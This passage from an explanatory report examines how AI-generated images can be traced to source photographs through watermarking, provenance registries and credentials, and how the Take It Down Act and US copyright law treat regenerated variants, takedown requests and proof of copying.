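1. Divide the training pictures into groups, such as all the pictures of one kind of object or all the works of one artist.
2. Add the same invisible watermark, which stands for a 160-bit string, to every picture in a group.
3. Train the generator on the marked pictures, with an extra penalty when the watermark in its output doesn't match the group.
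4. Read the bits from a generated picture and choose the group whose string is closest.

ProMark identified the right group for 83.1% of pictures from a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object, when it used a faint watermark, and for 91.1% when it used a stronger one. EKILA identified the right group for 38.0%.

Asnani and colleagues argue that the watermark shows causation, since a generator can only have learned it from marked pictures. That is true of the marked pictures as a group. But they found that ordinary training did not link the watermarks to the concepts well enough, so they added a penalty that trained the model directly to put the lizard mark on lizards. The mark may therefore show little more than that the model drew a lizard, and it can't show which lizard photographs influenced the image.

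ProMark supports 65,536 different watermarks, so marking two billion training pictures would leave about 30,000 sharing each watermark on average.

*TokenTrace* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) marks the inputs to the generator rather than the training pictures. One network slightly changes the numbers that represent a chosen word in the prompt, and another changes the starting noise. To check a picture, an examiner supplies a query such as "a photo of" the concept, and a decoder tries to recover that concept's code. Separate queries can identify an object and a style in the same picture. The table gives the share of pictures that each system attributed correctly in the paper's tests.

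| System | 23 painting styles | 1,000 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| EKILA | 43.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP similarity | 52.6% | 42.6% |
| ProMark | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| TokenTrace | 91.7% | 90.4% |

None of these tests involved an uploaded photograph. TokenTrace would suit a service that lets customers tune a model on their own pictures. If the photographer's boat had its own word in the prompt, each picture made with that word could contain a code for the boat. A picture made by uploading her photograph without using the word would not contain that code.

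### Records kept by the provider

A company that runs a generator could also keep the record itself. Singhi and colleagues propose a shared registry in which each company stores a DinoHash of every picture it generates and signs the hash with its own key. Anyone could submit a picture and learn whether the registry contains a close match and which company registered it.

A leaked registry might let someone reconstruct parts of users' prompts, so the proposal keeps the hashes encrypted. The registry computes distances between hashes without decrypting them, and several parties must cooperate to decrypt the result. The person searching doesn't reveal the picture either.

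Each generated picture needs its own hash, so the registry would grow quickly. DinoHash's hashes are 96 bits long. If the bits of unrelated hashes behave like independent coin tosses, a search of ten billion entries would have to accept at most 15 differing bits to keep chance matches to about one in 50 queries. Similar-looking pictures would add more false matches. Singhi and colleagues didn't test regeneration, so we don't know from their results how many regenerated pictures would stay within 15 bits.

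The registry also wouldn't show a photographer which source photograph was used, because it contains hashes of outputs. To identify the source, a company would have to store a hash of the uploaded photograph with the hash of the result. This would be a small technical change, but it would create a log of what customers uploaded.

### TraceDiffusion

*TraceDiffusion*, by Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), instead uses such a link to help hospitals share artificial X-rays that don't reveal any real patient. The program starts each new image from one named training image and then steers away from the person in it, so the hospital knows whose identity the result must not show.

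The program first runs the diffusion process backwards to turn the training image into noise. It then generates from that noise with the estimate

ε̂ = ε_c + w · (ε_c − ε_i)

where ε_c comes from a network that receives general attributes, such as hair colour or a diagnosis, and ε_i from a network that receives the person's identity. If w is −1, ε̂ equals ε_i and the model reproduces the person. If w is 0, only the attributes guide it. At w = 1, the setting that the researchers use, it moves away from the identity.

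A separate detector then compared each result with the entire training set. The table gives the share of images that matched someone in it.

| Images | Faces: source person | Faces: anyone else | X-rays: source patient | X-rays: anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction (w = −1) | 96.9% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| Attributes only (w = 0) | 40.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 15.3% |
| TraceDiffusion (w = 1) | 1.3% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% |
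| Real images of unseen people | – | 5.4% | – | 5.5% |

For faces, the method worked as designed. The detector rarely found the source person, and it matched other people about as often as it did for real strangers. Without the record, an examiner would have almost no chance of finding the source image through this kind of comparison.

The X-ray results show that relying on the record alone is risky. The log lists one patient as the source, but almost a quarter of the images match a different patient. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the attribute network, and suggest checking images during generation and steering again when one matches. They also say that the method has no formal guarantee and depends on how good the detectors are.

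### Objections and replies

Participation is voluntary, so a photograph without a credential may still be unaltered. IPTC hopes that people will one day treat a missing credential as a warning, but that would require most unaltered photographs to have one. If 5% of them had credentials and no altered ones did, a missing credential would multiply the odds of alteration by only 1.05. Treating it as a warning would also cast suspicion on anyone with an older camera.

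**People can bypass the system with open-weight models.** Someone who runs a generator on their own computer can delete the code that writes the manifest or the watermark. Singhi and colleagues accept that a registry can't cover every picture, so they use a detector for AI-generated images as a fallback. Their best version averaged 78% accuracy on a balanced test of four commercial generators. Even a perfect detector would only show that AI had made the picture, so the photographer would still have to search for and compare images.

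**Source records can reveal personal information.** A manifest may include the place and time of a photograph, and a prompt may contain personal details. C2PA advises getting consent before a tool stores prompts. The standard lets publishers redact sensitive information, but IPTC says that many tools don't yet support this well. It therefore recommends that news publishers remove all existing C2PA metadata and sign a new manifest containing only the facts they choose to vouch for.

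This protects a source in danger, but it removes the list of ingredients that tracing needs. Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, says, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." As a compromise, he suggests that a creator prove their identity to a trusted news organisation, which then signs publicly. The organisation could keep the full record private and disclose it in a dispute.

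Lookups raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Some send the whole picture to a repository, although C2PA also allows a program to read the watermark locally and send only the identifier. A repository that stores thumbnails to help people reject false matches holds copies of the pictures as well as provenance data.

**Credentials can be false.** A dishonest signer could name any photograph as the parent, and someone could photograph a fake on a screen with a signing camera and get a genuine signature. C2PA's main safeguard is to control who can sign. Companies that want their products on its trusted path must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence of their security, and the certificate records the security level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes a public directory of products that have passed.

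These controls make it harder to steal a key or misuse a program, but they don't stop someone from photographing a screen. They also don't protect a soft binding. Someone who copied a watermark onto an unrelated picture could make a lookup return another picture's genuine manifest, with a valid signature. A person comparing the picture with a stored thumbnail would probably notice if a portrait was matched to the manifest for a photograph of a harbour. A thumbnail might not be enough to distinguish two photographs of the same boat. The hard binding could distinguish them, but only for someone who still had the original file.

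## What the law requires: the Take It Down Act and copyright claims

Whether US law requires proof of a picture's source depends on the claim. If a stranger turns someone's holiday photograph into a fake nude and posts it online, the person shown can have it removed under the Take It Down Act without showing which photograph it came from. But a photographer who sues for copyright infringement over a generated image has to prove that someone made it from her photograph.

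### What a removal request has to show

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. It also requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal part took effect immediately, and the removal requirement took effect a year later.

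The Take It Down Act covers AI-made pictures as "digital forgeries", meaning intimate pictures of an identifiable person, made with software, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic ones. Both altered photographs and pictures generated from text alone can qualify.

A removal request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it is not consensual, and contact details. The Act doesn't require a source photograph, but the person must be recognisable in the picture by a face, a likeness or some other feature, such as a unique birthmark.

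Victims often couldn't supply the source photograph. Greeno (2025) describes a north Texas high school student who edited photographs of classmates, including nine girls, to make them appear nude. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025), a law professor's critique, describes the law's origins as involving "nudify" tools and public pictures from students' social media profiles. Someone with hundreds of pictures online may not know which one the tool used.

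The source can matter more in a criminal case. If the picture is authentic, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy. If it is a forgery, they must show that the person didn't consent to its publication. Finding the clothed original is one of the clearest ways to prove a forgery. Finding it can also affect the sentence for threatening to publish a picture of an adult, which is at most two years if the picture is authentic and 18 months if it is forged.

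Heavy transformation can take a picture outside the forgery offence. Nobody would mistake an oil painting for an authentic photograph, so publishing a painted nude of a real person probably isn't publishing a digital forgery. The removal duty uses the broader term "intimate visual depiction", which has no realism test. Platforms might therefore still have to remove a recognisable painting, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

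### Whether a regenerated variant is an "identical copy"

Only one provision of the Act requires a link between two pictures. After a valid request, a platform must remove the picture and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Act doesn't define "identical", and neither does the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025), which explains the bill. The report's summary mentions only "known copies", but this is probably shorthand for the same requirement, since the committee approved the bill without amendment.

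The table gives the most likely answers, going by the ordinary meaning of the word.

| Second picture | Identical copy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same file, posted again | Yes | Nothing has changed |
| The picture resized or recompressed | Probably | The file differs, but viewers see the same picture |
| The picture cropped or filtered | Doubtful | Viewers can see a difference |
| The picture after light img2img | Probably not | Every pixel is new, though it may look the same |
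| The same person in a new pose or setting | No | It is a different picture |

There is a reasonable argument for reading "identical" more widely. If it meant the same file, anyone could evade the rule by saving the picture in another format, which can't be what Congress intended. If it covers recompressed copies, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also cover a regenerated picture that looks exactly the same.

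The narrower reading still seems stronger. Copyright courts have used the phrase "substantially similar" for decades, but Congress chose the much stricter word "identical" for a duty backed by large fines. The 48-hour deadline also suits a comparison that software can make without much judgment. A regenerated variant that looks different is almost certainly a separate picture, and the person depicted would have to report it separately.

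The word "known" is puzzling too, since a platform doesn't need to identify a copy it already knows about. The word may limit the duty to copies the platform has noticed, or it may mean copies of a known picture, which the platform would have to look for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, tells businesses that they must find the copies and that people don't have to report duplicates. Miers calls this a soft monitoring mandate.

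A request to remove a new variant is no harder to write than the first request, because the victim doesn't have to show that the variant came from the earlier picture. The difficulty is finding the variant. Suppose someone posts one new variant a day for 30 days, the victim finds and reports each one immediately, and the platform removes each one at the deadline. She would have to send 30 requests, and for most of the month two variants would be online at any time.

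She could perhaps report several existing variants together by identifying the account that posted them, since the Act requires only enough information to locate the pictures. She couldn't report the next day's variant in advance, because the process covers pictures already published on the platform. If the platform ignored all 30 requests, she could complain to the FTC. Its form takes up to five images per report, so she would need six reports. Under the form's instructions, she would leave out duplicates but list any variants that don't count as duplicates.

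### Hashing and shared databases

The FTC's guidance for businesses goes further than the Act, but it is only advice. It suggests that platforms use technology such as hashing to stop removed pictures from reappearing, and that they share the hashes so other platforms can block the pictures. Hashes of pictures of minors would go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose service is also called Take It Down, and hashes of pictures of adults would go to StopNCII.org.

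Meta and the British charity SWGfL built StopNCII.org. According to its *FAQ*, the user's own device computes a hash of the picture, so the picture never leaves the device. The service sends the hash to participating companies, which check any matching upload against their own rules. It accepts deepfakes, and it uses PDQ and PhotoDNA to hash photographs. For videos it uses MD5, which finds only exact copies.

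The service warns that a cropped or filtered picture may not match the original's hash and may need its own. A lightly regenerated picture might match more readily than a cropped one, because both photograph hashes mainly record broad layout. A picture with a new pose or background would probably not match.

Users can submit only intimate pictures of themselves, so a woman can't protect herself in advance by submitting the clothed holiday photograph. This limit helps keep ordinary photographs from being removed. A nudify tool may leave the face, pose and background almost unchanged, and a perceptual hash can miss a change to one region, as Steinebach and Yannikos found with inpainting. A hash of the clothed photograph might therefore match the fake, but it would certainly match the clothed photograph too. Likewise, a platform that loosens its cut-off to catch more variants of a fake could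 start removing the ordinary photograph that the fake came from.

Lawyers advising companies differ in how much they expect from matching software. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says it is unclear what "reasonable efforts" means and suggests that platforms consider perceptual hashing, which can detect altered copies. Bernstein (2026), in *Unpacking The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Compliance Ambiguities*, doubts that smaller companies can reliably find "duplicate or slightly modified content at scale". WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* advises companies to record their searches. Law firms tend to recommend more than the law requires, so a suggestion to look for altered copies is weak evidence that the Act requires it.

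The Take It Down Act penalises platforms that fail to "reasonably comply", so a platform that ran a sensible search but missed a copy would have a good defence.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on May 19 and opened a website for complaints about platforms. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

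On May 20, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Its template letter cites the lack of any process for requesting removal and gives each company 48 hours to contact the agency, but states that it is not a formal finding of a violation. Treating nudify sites as covered platforms matters because these services hold the source photograph when they make the fake, though the removal duty doesn't require them to record or reveal that photograph.

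Criminal enforcement began sooner. WilmerHale reports that by June 2026 the Justice Department had announced a first conviction and another case, and the government had obtained a warrant to seize two domains that published forged intimate images. Orrick also reports two arrests by federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York.

These steps don't test how hard a platform must look for copies. The warning letters were about missing request forms, and the criminal cases are about people who published pictures. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still urged people to report platforms that miss the deadline, so the FTC will rely heavily on victims to find missed copies.

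The FTC may also lack the capacity to enforce the Act. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that regulating content moderation is hard and that the FTC isn't used to doing it. Earlier in the year, users of the chatbot Grok had flooded X with sexualised deepfakes of real people, which suggests how large the problem could be. Other countries are adopting similar deadlines. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes an amendment to a British bill that also gives platforms 48 hours.

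### How a photographer proves copying

Copyright law requires much more of the photographer. In the United States, she must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of her work, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). On the second point, courts ask whether the defendant actually used her photograph and, if so, whether the result took enough of what copyright protects.

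A plaintiff may have direct evidence that the defendant used her photograph, such as an admission or a Content Credential that lists the photograph as the parent. Otherwise she can rely on access and similarity. Access means that the defendant had a reasonable chance to see the photograph, not just a bare possibility of seeing it. She might show that it circulated widely or that she had emailed it to the defendant's business partner. If two works are so alike that independent creation is practically impossible, similarity alone can be enough to prove copying.

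Independent creation fully defeats a copyright infringement claim. Copyright doesn't give the first photographer on the quay exclusive rights to the view, so another tourist who takes nearly the same picture a minute later doesn't infringe.

Access works like the probability before a pairwise test, and similarity works like the test result, although courts don't calculate probabilities. With EditTrack, a positive result raised a suspicion of 1 in 100 to about even odds, just short of the civil standard of more likely than not. Evidence of access raises the starting probability, so the same similarity can then meet that standard.

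Strong evidence of access can't make up for weak similarity, however. The federal appeals court for the western states used to accept less similarity where access was clear, but it abandoned that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), partly because so much material is now online that access means very little.

### What img2img does to the proof

If someone made the painting from the photograph by img2img, they must have had access to the photograph, but the photographer still has to prove it. The best evidence is an editing service's upload record or a folder on the user's computer, and she can usually demand these only after she has identified someone to sue and persuaded a court that her claim is plausible.

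If her photograph appears in a published list of the generator's training pictures, the developer had access to it. This doesn't show that the user ever saw it, and whether a court should treat the developer's access as the user's is a difficult question.

Img2img also removes the most persuasive similarities. A shared accident, such as the pixelation in the two White House arrest pictures, is hard to explain except by copying. At high strength, the gull above the mast and the scratches on the hull disappear, leaving a red boat in a harbour under a large sky, which the other tourist's photograph also shows.

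This gives the defendant two plausible stories. He could say he used the other tourist's photograph, in which case the photographer's claim fails even though someone copied a photograph. Or he could say he typed "red fishing boat, storm, oil painting" and uploaded nothing. With an open model, he might prove this by running the same prompt with the same random seed and settings and getting the same painting. If he kept no record, his failure to reproduce it proves little, since changing a single setting can produce a different picture.

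Proving that a generated image came from a particular photograph would answer only the first of the two questions, whether there was copying. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), Jacobus Rentmeester had photographed Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop. Nike obtained copies of the picture and later made its own photograph of Jordan in a similar pose. The appeals court accepted that Rentmeester had done enough at that stage to raise a presumption of copying, but he lost because Nike had borrowed the general idea, not his particular combination of pose, setting, light and camera angle.

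A copyright claim over a painting made from the boat photograph at high strength could fail for the same reason. At low strength, the photographer has a much better claim. Copyright doesn't require identical pixels, so a regenerated picture can easily infringe the copyright in a photograph even if it probably isn't an "identical copy" under the Take It Down Act.

A change of medium doesn't prevent infringement either. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), Warhol's silkscreen portraits of Prince were known to come from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, so nobody had to trace the source. The dispute before the Supreme Court was about fair use, specifically the foundation's licensing of one portrait to a magazine. The court held that the purpose of that use did not favour the foundation, since Goldsmith also licensed her photograph to magazines.

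### Rulings and cases on image generators

Most major lawsuits over image generators concern training, so they have done little to settle how a copyright owner should link a particular output to a particular work.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photograph agency Getty sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in the High Court in London over the model's training and outputs. In 2023 the judge allowed Getty to add a claim about img2img, the feature that let users upload a picture and choose how strongly it influenced the result. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its training claim for lack of evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom, and also gave up its copyright claims over outputs. The court therefore never had to decide when an img2img output infringes its source.

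The judgment of November 2025 dealt with the remaining claims. The judge held that the Stable Diffusion model was not itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights don't store them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal this point. Getty won a narrow part of its trademark claim, because some outputs from early versions had carried recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks. These marks were good evidence that the model had learned from the agency's pictures, but they couldn't identify which photograph, if any, an output came from, for the same reason that ProMark can identify only a group of training pictures.

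Getty has also sued in the United States. Its complaint shows a photograph of two footballers beside a generated picture with similar players and a distorted Getty watermark. This comparison is much closer to what tracing requires, but a complaint contains allegations, not findings.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued Stability, Midjourney and others in California. In their first complaint, they conceded that an output made from a text prompt was unlikely to closely match any specific training image, which seriously weakened their claim that every output infringes. The judge dismissed most of the case in October 2023 but let the artists amend their complaint. In August 2024, he allowed revised infringement claims to proceed on the theory that the models themselves contain copies of the artists' works or were built to produce them. He decided only that the allegations were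 plausible. The artists could continue without first matching each output to a specific work, but they might still have to do so later.

Disney and Universal took a different approach when they sued Midjourney in June 2025. Their complaint compares generated pictures with film characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. Copyright can protect a character as well as a particular image of it, so the studios don't need to identify which film frame the model used. The photographer can't make this argument, because copyright doesn't protect the idea of a red boat in a harbour.

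A German court ruled a week after the Getty judgment that a model can contain copies of what it memorised. The music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT return recognisable lyrics from named songs, so the link between output and work was easy to show. Img2img output seldom keeps anything from the source photograph as distinctive as a line of a song.

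### What a missed or false link costs

A photographer can ask a platform to remove the painting without first filing a lawsuit, by sending it a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The notice must identify the copyrighted work, so she has to name her source photograph, which the Take It Down Act doesn't require victims to do.

| | Take It Down request | DMCA notice | Copyright lawsuit |
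|---|---|---|---|
| Link required | From the picture to a person | From the picture to a named work | From the picture to a named work, with enough protected content taken |
| How the claimant shows it | Identification of the picture and a good-faith statement | Identification of both and a good-faith statement | Evidence that copying is more likely than not |
| If the poster disagrees | The Act provides no procedure | The poster can send a counter-notice | The court decides |
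| A regenerated variant | Probably needs a new request | Usually needs a new notice | Can infringe like any other copy |

The person depicted still has a claim if a link between two variants is missed, though she has to search more and file more requests. A missed link usually ends a photographer's claim. If the photographer files a notice and the poster objects, the platform can restore the painting after 10 to 14 business days unless she sues. If she sues, she needs evidence she may not have, and a US court can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

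Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks much more by leaving material up than by removing it. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, so leaving up 100 identical copies could cost about $5.3 million if each counted separately. The Act protects a platform from claims over material it removes in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

The possible penalty gives platforms a strong reason to remove disputed posts. If a post were worth $5 to the platform, and wrongly leaving it up always led to the full penalty, removing it would be cheaper whenever the chance of a violation exceeded about 1 in 10,600. Real enforcement is far less certain, but even if the penalty were a hundred times less likely, removal would still be cheaper when the chance of a violation exceeded about 1 in 100. Branum, quoted by CyberScoop, expects platforms to remove anything they can't verify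 within 48 hours.

A false link therefore mainly harms the person who posted the picture. Miers points out that the Act has no penalty for a false request and gives the uploader no opportunity to dispute one. Bernstein sees some room for platforms to review requests, because the protection for good-faith removal applies only where facts or circumstances make the unlawful publication apparent. It is still unclear whether a platform must act on every request that includes the required elements or can first check whether the claim is true.

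Suppose a platform treats regenerated variants as identical copies and sets a loose threshold for matching. A woman reports a fake nude of herself, and the software also removes a lawful picture that a different woman posted, because the two share a pose and a plain background. Nobody filed a request about the second woman's picture, so she has no statement to challenge. This is a good reason to have a person check any match that isn't nearly exact.

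Copyright law gives a wrongly accused person more protection than the Take It Down Act does. The other tourist, whose photograph of the boat looks like a copy of the photographer's, can send a counter-notice, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement in a notice can be liable for damages. An honest mistake based on a high similarity score wouldn't normally count as knowing misrepresentation. The tourist might still lose two weeks of sales, or pay a lawyer to show that he took the picture himself. His best evidence would be the original camera file and the frames he took just before and after it, which a comparison of the two published pictures wouldn't include.
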